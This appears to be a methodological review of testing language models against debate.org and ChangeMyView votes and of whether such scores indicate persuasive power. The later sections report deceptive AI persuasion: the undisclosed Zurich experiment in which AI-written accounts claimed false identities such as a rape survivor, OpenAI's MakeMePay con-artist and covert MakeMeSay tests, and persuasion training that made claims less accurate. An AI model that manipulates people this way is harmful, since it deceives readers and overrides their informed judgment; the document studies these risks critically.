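Debate.org's voters had some advantages over paid annotators. They could choose debates that interested them, and they had less reason to rush because they weren't paid by the task. Many also explained their votes in writing, which lets researchers see what they responded to. An explanation that discusses the last rebuttal, for example, suggests that the voter read to the end.

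Voters also saw both sides, which matters most for judging reasonableness. The experts scored 15 qualities, including whether an argument answers the objections one would expect. On this quality, 231 of the 304 texts received the lowest score and only one the highest. Short comments rarely have room for a rebuttal, and opening speeches come before the opponent has said anything. Readers of a debate with several rounds can see whether an argument holds up against a determined reply, which annotators who judge arguments one at a time cannot.

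These advantages make the votes worth keeping, but they do not show that voters preferred the more cogent or reasonable side. To test this, researchers could ask experts who have not seen the votes or user profiles to score both sides of a few hundred debates for cogency and reasonableness. They could then check how often voters chose the higher-scoring side. Votes for that side would be most informative when they came from people who had disagreed with it beforehand, since loyalty could not explain them.

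## Testing language models against recorded votes

To test a language model on a debate corpus, researchers give it a debate, ask who won and compare its answer with the votes. A model can score well because it has seen related answers, or because the recorded winners follow a simple pattern such as "the longer side wins". Researchers therefore have to decide how to divide the data and which simpler methods to compare the model with.

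### Dividing the data

When a model is trained on votes, all the votes on a debate should be in either the training set or the test set. Suppose 70 percent of a debate's readers prefer Pro. If some of their votes are in the training set, a model can memorize that Pro won and match about 70 percent of that debate's votes in the test set, without learning anything that helps it predict votes on a new debate.

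Whether the same users can appear in both the training and test sets depends on the research question. Malone and colleagues predicted users' later stances from their earlier ones, so every user had to be in both. A study of how well traits predict the votes of new users should put each user in only one set. Someone who voted on five abortion debates has the same profile in all five and probably the same opinion, so a classifier could learn that person's answer instead of a pattern that holds for others. Separating debates as well as users reduces the usable data. If researchers set aside a fifth of each for testing, and votes are spread evenly, they can use 64 percent of the votes for training and 4 percent for testing, but must discard the other 32 percent.

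It also helps to train on earlier debates and test on later ones, as a real forecaster would have to. Near-duplicate propositions should go in the same training or test set, since "Abortion should be illegal" and "Abortion should be banned" attract the same arguments and often the same voters. Software that measures similarity will probably also flag "Abortion should be legal", which belongs with them. The strictest test leaves every debate on an issue out of the training data.

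A zero-shot model answers without any training on the corpus, but researchers still have to choose a prompt. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-4's accuracy was 79.72 percent when the prompt called the two sides "Pro" and "Con" and 86.22 percent when it called them "1" and "-1". The higher figure is the paper's main result. Choosing the labels on one set of debates and measuring accuracy on another would have avoided any advantage from picking the best of several attempts.

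Votes on the same debate are not independent, because a model that misreads a proposition may get every vote on that debate wrong. Statements by the same user are not independent either. With six votes per debate and a correlation of 0.2 between a model's successes on the same debate, the margin of error rises from 3.5 points to 5. Elbouanani and colleagues allowed for this by clustering their standard errors by debate.

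To compare two models on the same debates, it is best to look only at the debates where one was right and the other wrong. If model A alone was right on b debates and model B alone on c, McNemar's test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. With 833 debates, 90 successes for A alone and 60 for B alone give 900 / 150, or 6. That is a significant difference, even though the two accuracies are only 3.6 points apart and their separate margins of error could overlap.

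### What a score has to beat

Each of six baselines tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Baseline | What it does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always gives the most common answer | Uneven labels make the task look easier than it is |
| Length only | Picks the side that wrote more | The model may be rewarding effort or volume |
| Traits only | Ignores the debate | The model may be guessing what voters already believed |
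| Text only | Ignores the voter | The traits may add nothing |
| Trained classifier | Learns from other votes in the corpus | The input contains information the model did not use |
| People | Answer the same questions from the same material | The task may be hard for anyone |

Another baseline for predicting a voter's stance after a debate is the stance they recorded before it. Most debate.org voters kept their stance, so this baseline would be hard to beat, and accuracy on the voters who changed is worth reporting separately.

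Some of these baselines overlap. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* used 22,265 arguments by self-declared Democrats and Republicans and found that language models could infer a debater's party from the text. A text-only model's predictions may therefore still depend on the debater's politics.

*Have You Been Convinced?* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026) tested whether two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-oss-20B, could tell if the poster had changed their view in each of 384 long CMV discussions. Both performed at about chance, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.50. The study's own system maps which statements support or attack the poster's claim and calculates how far the attacks weaken it. Its best F1 score was 0.57, compared with 0.27 and 0.16 for the language models. But posters changed their view in 202 of the discussions, so a program that always answered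 "yes", the majority class, would have an F1 of 0.69.

Discussion length might also have revealed some of the answers. Among the 500 discussions Bhargava and colleagues started with, those with a delta averaged 78 sentences and those without one averaged 108. A discussion without a delta has no natural endpoint, so part of this difference may come from how the researchers cut the text.

Partway through a discussion, Freeborn and colleagues asked two Llama 3.1 models how likely the poster was to award a delta. They evaluated the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The larger model scored 0.312, or 0.238 after an adjustment fitted to a small amount of data. Both scores are worse than the roughly 0.231 achieved by a reference forecast that gives every discussion the same average probability.

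The adjustment also raised the larger model's F1 from 0.555 to 0.776. If a share p of discussions end in a delta, the constant forecast has a Brier score of p(1 − p), and 0.231 fits a p of about 0.64. In that case, always predicting a delta would give an F1 of 0.78, about the same as the adjusted model's.

### GPT-4 and the votes on debate.org

Rescala and colleagues ran the first full test of language models on DDO's individual votes, using 833 political debates with 4,871 votes. They also collected answers from crowdworkers for a smaller set on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, with 751 votes. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on three questions: which debater made the more convincing arguments, which side a voter agreed with before the debate, and which side the voter agreed with afterwards. The possible answers were Pro, Con and Tie.

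For the first question, the model received the proposition and the debate. For the second, it received the proposition and the voter's demographics, and for the third, it received all three. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| | Better debater | Stance before | Stance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 833 debates | 751 votes | 751 votes |
| GPT-4 | 60.50 | 42.82 | 44.38 |
| Other three models | 24.91 to 42.74 | 41.39 to 41.73 | 38.97 to 42.28 |
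| Four models combined | 61.94 | 45.91 | 46.86 |
| Individual voters | 60.69 | | |
| Crowdworkers | | 39.32 | 39.86 |
| Trained classifier | | 55.34 | |
| Random guessing | 33.33 | 33.33 | 33.33 |

GPT-4 was clearly the best at picking the better debater. The four models performed almost equally well on stances. Adding voters' positions on the big issues, or asking the models to reason first, made little difference. With both changes, GPT-4 scored 45.03 percent on the stance before the debate, compared with 42.70 percent with neither.

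The trained classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Rescala and colleagues trained a separate one for each issue on voters' demographics and positions on the big issues. The classifiers' much higher accuracy suggests that the profiles contained information the language models did not use. However, the classifiers had the advantage of learning from other votes how debate.org users with a given profile tended to answer. The big issues also include all three topics, so a voter's profile could contain the opinion the classifier had to predict. Rescala and colleagues describe the evaluation only as 20-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on 19 parts of the data and tests on the remaining one. If votes by the same person fell into different parts, the classifiers could also have learned individual voters' opinions.

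### What "on par with humans" means here

Rescala and colleagues conclude that the models performed "on par with humans", but for the two stance questions those humans were crowdworkers guessing what a stranger had answered years earlier. A typical task described a progressive Christian woman with a graduate degree and no declared party, and asked whether she would support legal gay marriage. The median worker took 11 minutes to guess the voter's stance before the debate, read the debate, guess the stance after it, judge the debaters and justify each answer. The result shows that GPT-4 was about as good as hurried crowdworkers at guessing voters' stances, but it does not show that GPT-4 understood the arguments as well as the voters did.

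Crowdworkers also judged which debater had argued better, but the published results do not include their accuracy on that question. The human figure given for it, 60.69 percent, is how often voters agreed with the majority on their debate, and it may be inflated if the majority included their own vote. Voters were each giving their own opinion, while GPT-4 had to name the side that most of them preferred.

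The study also compares the scores only with random guessing, and a majority-class baseline could score much higher. If a fifth of voters were undecided before the debate and the rest split evenly, always answering "Pro" would be right 40 percent of the time, which would match the crowdworkers and come within three points of GPT-4. On the question of who debated better, if a tenth of the debates were ties and Con won 59.4 percent of the others, the share in *GRASP*'s larger sample, always answering "Con" would score 53.5 percent. GPT-4 would then lead the baseline by 7 points, compared with its 27-point lead over random guessing.

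The same problem affects the combined model, which used logistic regression to turn the four models' answers into one prediction. It could have learned from its training votes which answer was most common. Some of its three-point gain over GPT-4 on stance before the debate may come from that rather than from combining different insights. The majority-class score would be easy to calculate from the published data.

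### Numbers that do not match

Some of the study's figures conflict. The accuracy of the trained classifier is 58.25 percent in the text and 55.34 percent in the main table. The three issues have 50, 51 and 31 debates, which add up to 132, but the total in the text is 121. In the introduction, the results of about 42 percent for Mistral and 39.86 percent for crowdworkers are for stance before the debate, but in the table they are for stance after it. Rescala and colleagues revised the paper between March and October 2024, so some numbers may come from different versions.

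Another conflict affects how the models rank. Mistral's accuracy on stance after the debate is 42.28 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 32.06 to 38.28 percent. An interval made by resampling the same answers should contain the estimate. The likely cause is that the estimate left out the many cases where Mistral gave no usable answer, while the interval counted them as wrong.

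Other rows support this explanation. On the question of which debater was better, the researchers could extract an answer from 95.08 percent of Llama 2's responses. Multiplying its accuracy of 24.91 percent by that share gives 23.7 percent, almost exactly the middle of its interval. The same calculation works for Mistral on that question. If the explanation is right, Mistral's score on stance after the debate was about 35 percent with missing answers counted as errors, which is close to random guessing, even though Mistral ranks second to GPT-4 in the table.

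Extracting the answers could itself have introduced errors. Llama 2 almost never replied with a single word as instructed, so the researchers took the first "Pro", "Con" or "Tie" in its response. A reply such as "Pro makes some good points, but Con wins" would count as a vote for Pro. Researchers should check a sample of replies by hand and report how many had no answer.

The small differences between models on stance before the debate are not meaningful. GPT-3.5 scored 41.73 percent in one table and 42.94 percent in another that describes the same set-up. This 1.2-point gap is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

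### Why the same task can give 60 or 86 percent

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, GPT-4 also predicted which side had the more convincing arguments, scoring 86.22 percent. That study kept only debates that a side had won by more than two votes, so it did not test GPT-4 on ties or close results. Rescala and colleagues included both, but used only political debates. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4. A score from one study therefore cannot serve as a baseline for the other.

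On the easier debates, Llama 2 70B was right 65.69 percent of the time, slightly less often than always choosing whoever spoke last, which was right 67.53 percent of the time. Two earlier systems trained on DDO scored 78.89 and 80.04 percent, though not on the same sample.

For the human comparison, two of the study's authors each judged 75 debates. They got 58 and 59 right, and GPT-4 got 63 right on the same debates. A lead of four or five debates is too small to show that GPT-4 was better. The comparison was still fairer than one with crowdworkers guessing strangers' opinions, because the people and the model did the same task.

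The study also tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored the last speaker, using a sample in which speaking last gave no advantage. With the sides labeled "A" and "B", GPT-3.5 chose Pro in 61 percent of the debates where Pro spoke last and 33 percent of those where Con did. For GPT-4 the figures were 55 and 45 percent. This tendency would raise a model's score on the full corpus, because the last speaker usually wins there.

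Asking a model for the loser instead of the winner is a simple way to check its consistency. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 84.49 to 80.94 percent with the same labels, but GPT-3.5's fell from 82.04 to 37.72 percent. GPT-3.5 had often named the winner when asked for the loser, so its high score depended on the wording of the question.

### Newer models on debate.org

The most recent test on DDO, by Elbouanani and colleagues, used two Qwen3 models, Qwen2.5-32B, and Llama 3 70B. In one part of the study, a model read both sides of an original debate in order and replied as a participant, and the researchers recorded which debater it favored. The model favored 56.9 percent of the 4,149 winners in the comparison; chance would be about 50 percent.

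This is lower than one might expect from newer models, but the models were not asked to predict the vote. Their preferences also showed a stronger political pattern than the human votes. They preferred left-wing debaters in 61.27 percent of eligible comparisons and right-wing debaters in 32.65 percent. Some of the disagreement with voters may therefore reflect the models' political leanings rather than their ability to recognize a convincing case. Asking the same models to predict the winner would help separate the two.

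Such a pattern can also change with training, so a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In separate conversations with simulated speakers, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on political articles from Wikipedia accepted left-wing speakers' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing speakers'. After the model was trained on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, it accepted right-wing speakers' arguments 1.2 points more often.

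Elbouanani and colleagues left out proprietary models because running so many conversations on them would have cost too much. None of these DDO tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may score higher than GPT-4 and the open models did.

### Would this reply change your view?

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models, including the newer proprietary model GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies from Tan and colleagues' CMV corpus. Each pair had one direct reply to the original post that earned a delta and one that did not. They chose the unsuccessful reply at random from the same discussion, whereas Tan and colleagues had looked for one with similar vocabulary.

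Each prompt included only one reply. In the main test, the prompt told the model that it had written the original post and asked whether the reply had changed its view. Agreement with the real posters was low, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5.

These values are easy to convert into accuracy. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so expected agreement is 50 percent however often a model says "yes". The formula for kappa then becomes

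κ = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2 × accuracy − 1

GPT-5.5 was therefore right about 58.9 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini about 54 percent. In Tan and colleagues' more closely matched pairs, choosing the longer opening reply gave the right answer about 60 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because comparing two replies is a different task from judging one, but a length-only baseline on the new pairs would show whether GPT-5.5 did better than choosing by length.

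Models with similar accuracy made very different errors. When asked whether a reply had changed their view, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered "yes" for about 80 percent of the replies and GLM-4.7 for about 33 percent, yet they were right 54 and 56 percent of the time. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on the answers. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight predicted fewer changes of view. Gemini's share of "yes" answers fell from about 80 to 20 percent, while its accuracy changed by no more than about one percentage point.

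Most replies on CMV do not earn a delta, so an observer could realistically expect few, and the prompt did not say that half of these replies had earned one. Asking models which of two replies earned the delta would remove this problem, since a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" could not affect the answer.

### Which features persuaded posters and models

Chen and colleagues used logistic regression to find which features were associated with a changed view for posters and for models. An odds ratio above 1 means that the odds of a change rise as the feature increases, and a ratio below 1 means that they fall.

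| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| A link to another page | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Fewer words in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| More definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| More use of "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Lists or similar formatting | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |

The clearest difference between posters and models is in the effect of shared vocabulary. Replies that used words that were not in the post were more likely to persuade posters but less likely to persuade models. This suggests that posters valued points they had not considered.

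The difference in formatting is probably not real. The two odds ratios are nearly identical. Only the models' result is significant, but their regression pooled eight judgments of every reply, so it had eight times as much data and could detect a smaller effect.

Chen and colleagues also report that the models were more affected than people by the length of the original post and by how often it used words such as "I" and "my". The design can't support this comparison because each pair contains one successful and one failed reply to the same post. The post's features therefore cannot by themselves predict which replies the poster credited, but the models could still answer "yes" to both replies on one post and "no" to both on another.

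Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded posters 41.67 percent of the time and models 24.34 percent of the time on average. Only about 60 replies, 1 percent of the total, were of this kind, so the margin of error on the posters' figure is around 12 points. The models seem less receptive to such replies, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### A failing model or a noisy label?

Low agreement could mean that the models misjudge what persuades people. It could also mean that a single poster's delta is an unreliable measure of persuasion, because posters do not credit every reply that persuades them.

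The effect of such missing deltas can be estimated. Let T be the share of persuasive replies that a model accepts and F the share of unpersuasive ones. If a share e of the replies recorded as failures did persuade the poster, and the model accepts these as often as other persuasive replies, then

recorded κ = (1 − e) × (T − F)

If a fifth of the recorded failures were actually successes that received no delta, GPT-5.5's kappa without this error would be 0.178 / 0.8, or 0.22, instead of 0.178. For GPT-5.5 to be a perfect judge, 82 percent of the recorded failures would have to be successes. Missing deltas alone are therefore very unlikely to explain the low agreement.

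But even an accurate label can be hard to predict from the text. Whether a reply changes someone's view depends on what they already know, how firmly they hold the view and perhaps their mood that day, and the models saw only the post and the reply. A perfect reader of the text might still be right only 60 percent of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with one another than with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. They suggest that the models share a way of judging that people do not. But unpredictable posters would produce the same pattern. Two copies of that perfect reader would always agree with each other and still have a kappa of only 0.2 with the posters.

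The lowest kappa, 0.190 between GLM-4.7 and Gemini, also understates how similar their judgments were. The two models answered "yes" at such different rates that their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. The reported figures imply that Gemini accepted roughly 97 percent of the replies that GLM accepted. The models ranked the replies similarly, but Gemini had a lower threshold for answering "yes".

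The opposite effects of new vocabulary are better evidence that the models don't use the text as well as they could, because if they did, they would favor the same features that predict real deltas. Bhargava and colleagues' results also suggest this. A logistic regression on four simple features, such as the number of attacks on the poster's claim, reached an AUC of 0.59 on discussions where the language models were near 0.5. With only 384 discussions, though, the estimate of that advantage is imprecise.

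One response is to use a language model to describe the text and a trained classifier to predict the outcome. *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) had models rate CMV arguments on qualities such as how interesting they were and how likely people would be to share them, then trained a random forest, another method based on decision trees, on the ratings. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) similarly has a model score an argument on separate persuasion strategies, and a classifier can be trained on those scores. If such a classifier predicts outcomes much better than the same model does when asked directly, the model detected useful features but weighted them poorly in its own answer.

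Models look better when they are tested against labels that combine many people's judgments. Sternlicht and colleagues compared models with annotators who had rated the same debate speeches. Several models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Bigger models were not always better, since Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B both outperformed GPT-4o. The strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Rating a speech is a different task from predicting one person's change of mind, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty on CMV comes from having a single judge.

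The CMV test itself still lacks a human score. Researchers could show people the same posts and replies, one at a time and without the deltas, and ask them the question that the models answered as observers. With 1,000 replies, the margin of error would be about 3 points. If people were right about 59 percent of the time, GPT-5.5's result would be what to expect from any outside reader. If they were right 70 percent of the time, the text would clearly contain information that the model did not use.

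## Whether benchmark scores show a model's power to persuade

Researchers who test models on recorded votes often want to know how well the models can persuade people. Predicting who won an old debate is harmless, but a model that argues as well as the winners could help run a propaganda campaign. If models that judge arguments well were also good at persuading, an inexpensive test on archived debates could serve as a warning without exposing anyone to the model's arguments.

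### From recognising an argument to changing a mind

The inference from a high score to a persuasive model needs four things to be true.

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model recognised what convinced people | It may have relied on length, voters' prior opinions or memorized results |
| Other audiences respond to the same things | Debate.org voters and CMV posters had chosen to spend time on arguments |
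| The model can write what it recognises | Spotting a telling example is easier than thinking of one |
| People who read the model's text change their minds | They may admire the argument and keep their view, or soon change back |

A model can turn recognition into writing by drafting many replies, judging them all and sending only the best. If the drafts' persuasiveness and the judge's scores follow normal distributions, choosing the best of k drafts raises persuasiveness on average by

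gain = r × σ × mₖ

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the drafts' actual persuasiveness, σ is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the drafts, and mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 drafts. If the share of readers a draft converts has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a judge with an r of 0.2 adds 0.7 points and one with an r of 0.6 adds 2.1. A better judge helps only if the drafts differ in persuasiveness. We can't infer r from a judge's score on a corpus, because replies by different people may be easier to tell apart than 16 drafts by one model.

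A low score does not show that a model is unpersuasive, either. GPT-5.5 was right only about 59 percent of the time when predicting whether a CMV reply had earned a delta, yet much older models have written replies that earned deltas at several times the usual rate. Writing such a reply takes one good point against the post, while predicting the delta requires working out which of several reasonable points a particular stranger will credit.

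### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI tested its models' writing directly. According to the system card for o3-mini, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2025) collected existing posts and persuasive human replies from CMV, then had models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators saw a post with a reply from either a person or a model and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

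The result is a percentile, which OpenAI defines as the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model is rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored about 80 to 90 percent. OpenAI classed o3-mini's persuasion risk as "medium" and saw no "clear superhuman performance", which it placed well above the 95th percentile.

This percentile ranks replies rather than people. Because OpenAI picked persuasive human replies, outscoring 80 percent of them is harder than outscoring 80 percent of everything people post on CMV.

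The five-point scale may also have made the 95 percent mark impossible to reach. No model can outscore a human reply that received a 5. If a tenth of the human replies received a 5, a model that always received a 5 would outscore only 90 percent of them, or 95 percent if each tie counted as half a win. The distribution of the human ratings would show the highest percentage a model could have reached.

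The evaluators had not written the posts, and the test did not record whether anyone changed their opinion. Like Dönmez and Falenska's comparison with crowdworkers, it therefore measures how persuasive a reply looks to a third party. Together, the two results are good evidence that outside readers prefer the models' replies, but not that the original posters would have preferred them.

The models' training data may also include the posts. A model trained on a discussion could repeat an argument that had already won a delta there, which would not show that it could persuade someone on a new question.

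### How OpenAI moved away from the test

OpenAI was still using the CMV test in its *Deep Research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025 for an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI wrote that the agent's arguments were impressive but that it was too slow and costly for a mass campaign, a limitation the percentile cannot show. OpenAI also said it was reconsidering its approach. The influence operations it had detected often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, and a test of single replies measures neither.

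Two days later, in the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) listed only two persuasion tests, and both used GPT-4o in place of a human target. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without making it suspicious. The ranking in MakeMePay depended on the measure. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57 percent of conversations, the highest rate, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3, but deep research obtained more money in total.

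Testing persuasion on simulated listeners avoids the need to recruit people but can reward the wrong behavior. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared six persuaders on three kinds of simulated listener. Five of the persuaders were language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sixth only repeated that the proposition was true or false. This repetition came first in one ranking and second in another when ordinary language models played the listener, but last when the listener's beliefs changed according to explicit rules of probability.

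Moore and colleagues did not test the six persuaders on people, so the correct ranking is unknown. Their rule-based listener also matched the belief changes of real participants only slightly better than the other two listeners did. Still, a test that ranks repetition above most leading models is probably measuring a weakness of the listener.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for the most dangerous capabilities. The framework covers harms that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria. OpenAI planned to rely instead on its rules against political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium"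 risk for persuasion. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

In its first system card under the new framework, for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI assessed the models for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a risk tier for "harmful manipulation".

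### The undisclosed experiment on ChangeMyView

Researchers at the University of Zurich measured how the original posters reacted, which OpenAI's test did not. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts replied to 1,061 new CMV posts without disclosing that language models had written the replies. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system, according to *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running.

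| Who wrote the reply | What the writer had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic version | The post | 16.8% | 12 to 23% |
| Personalized version | The post and the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13 to 25% |
| Community-aligned version | The post, after training on replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5 to 14% |
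| CMV users | Not controlled | 2.7% | 2 to 3% |

For the personalized version, another language model guessed the poster's traits from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. All three versions wrote 16 drafts per post, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content before it went online.

The community-aligned version, which had been trained on past winning replies, did worst. This is a reason not to treat an archive of successful replies as a guide to writing new ones, since a model may copy the forum's tone without learning what made the arguments work. But the result may partly reflect the choice of models, because the community-aligned version used only GPT-4o, while the others also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

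The experiment randomized posts among the three versions, not between models and people. CMV users chose which posts to answer, and some of their replies were probably casual remarks. The models' replies usually appeared within about 15 minutes, but the researchers report that their results held after accounting for timing. They also compared the models with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic version had a higher success rate than about 98 percent of these users, so casual commenters alone are unlikely to explain its lead.

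More than half of the 1,061 posts were later deleted and excluded from the analysis, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the models earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human rate.

One can also calculate OpenAI's statistic for this experiment. If p is the model's delta rate and q the human one, and each tie counts as half a win, the probability that a random reply from the model does better than a random human one is

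0.5 + (p − q) / 2

For the generic version this gives 57 percent, far below the 80 to 90 percent in OpenAI's test. The two results are compatible because most replies of either kind earn no delta and therefore tie. Depending on the outcome and the comparison group, the same replies can rank above 98 percent of regular users, earn six times as many deltas as the average human reply, or beat a random human reply 57 percent of the time. A percentile for persuasion therefore means little unless both are stated.

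The experiment became public in April 2025, when CMV's moderators told the forum's users about it. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-written comments, and the moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent. They also reported that some accounts had claimed false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

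Because of the false identities, the delta rates also mix skill in argument with the advantages of lying. A poster could have changed their mind in response to an invented experience, which an honest opponent could not have offered.

### Experiments that randomly assign the persuader

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, randomly assigned 900 people in the United States to debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

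When GPT-4 had personal information about a participant, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. The 95 percent interval for this increase is wide, from 26 to 161 percent. If human opponents would have moved 30 percent of participants, an 81 percent increase in the odds means GPT-4 would have moved about 44 percent. Without personal information, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from human opponents in persuasiveness.

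In the DDO study by Rescala and colleagues, GPT-4 was only slightly better than crowdworkers at predicting a voter's stance from similar traits. In a live debate, it did not need to make that prediction because it already knew which side to argue. A model can therefore score poorly at guessing people's opinions and still be good at using personal information to persuade them.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalization changed opinions by less than one percentage point on average. In the Zurich experiment, the personalized version also led the generic one by about one point, but the margin of error was around eight points, so that result is compatible with a large benefit or none. The British estimate is more precise,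 though it may not apply to every way of using personal information.

Training and prompting mattered more. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 percent more so. A benchmark score for an ordinary version of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how persuasive someone could make it.

One of the training methods used a separate model to recognize persuasive replies. That model learned from earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most, and the system sent that reply. The system chose among drafts as in the formula above, but its judge had learned from measured changes of opinion, not from debate votes or deltas. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A corpus that rewarded sound arguments could therefore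 rank the most persuasive models too low.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue against participants' views on propositions from Salvi's study, and asked participants for a new rating from 0 to 100 after each message. An algorithm split 84 of the participants into two groups. One group finished an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other finished 44 points closer, after moving a long way early in the conversation and then partly drifting back. A vote at the end of a debate can therefore miss both the early movement and the partial return. The result doesn't show that people come in two types, because the algorithm was bound to find two groups.

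### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have scored a set of models on DDO or CMV and then compared those scores with the models' measured effects on people. Salvi and Rescala both studied GPT-4, but results from one model cannot show whether better judges are also better persuaders. OpenAI tested several models, but GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all fell within the same ten-point range, so their scores differ too little to show this either.

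Hackenburg and colleagues have already done the expensive part of such a study, which is measuring how much 19 models changed people's opinions. Many of these were versions of open models, so researchers could run corpus benchmarks on them and compare the scores with the opinion changes. With 19 models, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.6. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with the same probability would take about 29 models.

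A strong correlation between corpus scores and measured persuasion would not by itself show that one ability depends on the other. Larger models tend to be better at most language tasks, so they could lead on both measures for that reason alone. Researchers could check whether the corpus score still predicts persuasion among models with similar scores on general knowledge and reasoning. If it doesn't, a general benchmark would be just as useful for warning that a model is persuasive.

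The archives could also supply better human replies to compare with a model's in an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an archived CMV post with either its delta-winning reply or a model's reply, and ask for their opinion before and after. This would repeat OpenAI's comparison but measure change of opinion. If the experiment included only people who agreed with the post at the start, their position would be closer to the original poster's.

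### Replaying debate.org to language models

Debate corpora can also be useful without their votes, as a source of arguments that people wrote to beat a real opponent. Elbouanani and colleagues used DDO this way, with language models as the audience.

The researchers showed models both sides of a debate and also ran conversations in which a model heard from only one debater. They kept that debater's first message and lightly edited the later ones to address the model instead of the original opponent. Human checkers judged that 93 of 100 edited messages kept the original position and argument without adding a new claim.

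When a single debater argued with a model, the model's final reply challenged the debater in 62.8 percent of conversations, accepted the argument in 20.7 percent and amplified it in 0.7 percent. After adjustment for the debater's apparent expertise, style and other factors, models were 7.6 percentage points more likely to accept or amplify a left-wing debater's argument than a right-wing debater's.

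Elbouanani and colleagues could not explain this gap from the archive, because left-wing and right-wing debaters usually defended different positions. The archive also had few long exchanges, as only 362 of its 7,075 single-debater conversations reached five turns. They therefore added conversations with simulated speakers on 62 political propositions. Some speakers chose the side that suited their politics, while others had to defend an assigned side with arguments typical of their politics. The table shows how often the models accepted or amplified the speaker's argument on the fifth turn.

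| Source of the arguments | Left-wing speaker | Radical right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org users | 39.0% | 3.3% |
| Simulated speakers who chose their side | 81.9% | 18.6% |
| Simulated speakers assigned a progressive position | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Simulated speakers assigned a conservative position | 37.0% | 10.8% |

Holding the position constant reduced the adjusted gap between left-wing and right-wing speakers from 36.5 to 13.6 points. Much of the models' apparent preference for left-wing speakers therefore came from the positions those speakers chose. The rest could come from the values they appealed to, or from differences in how well the simulated speakers argued, although human checkers looked for arguments of similar quality.

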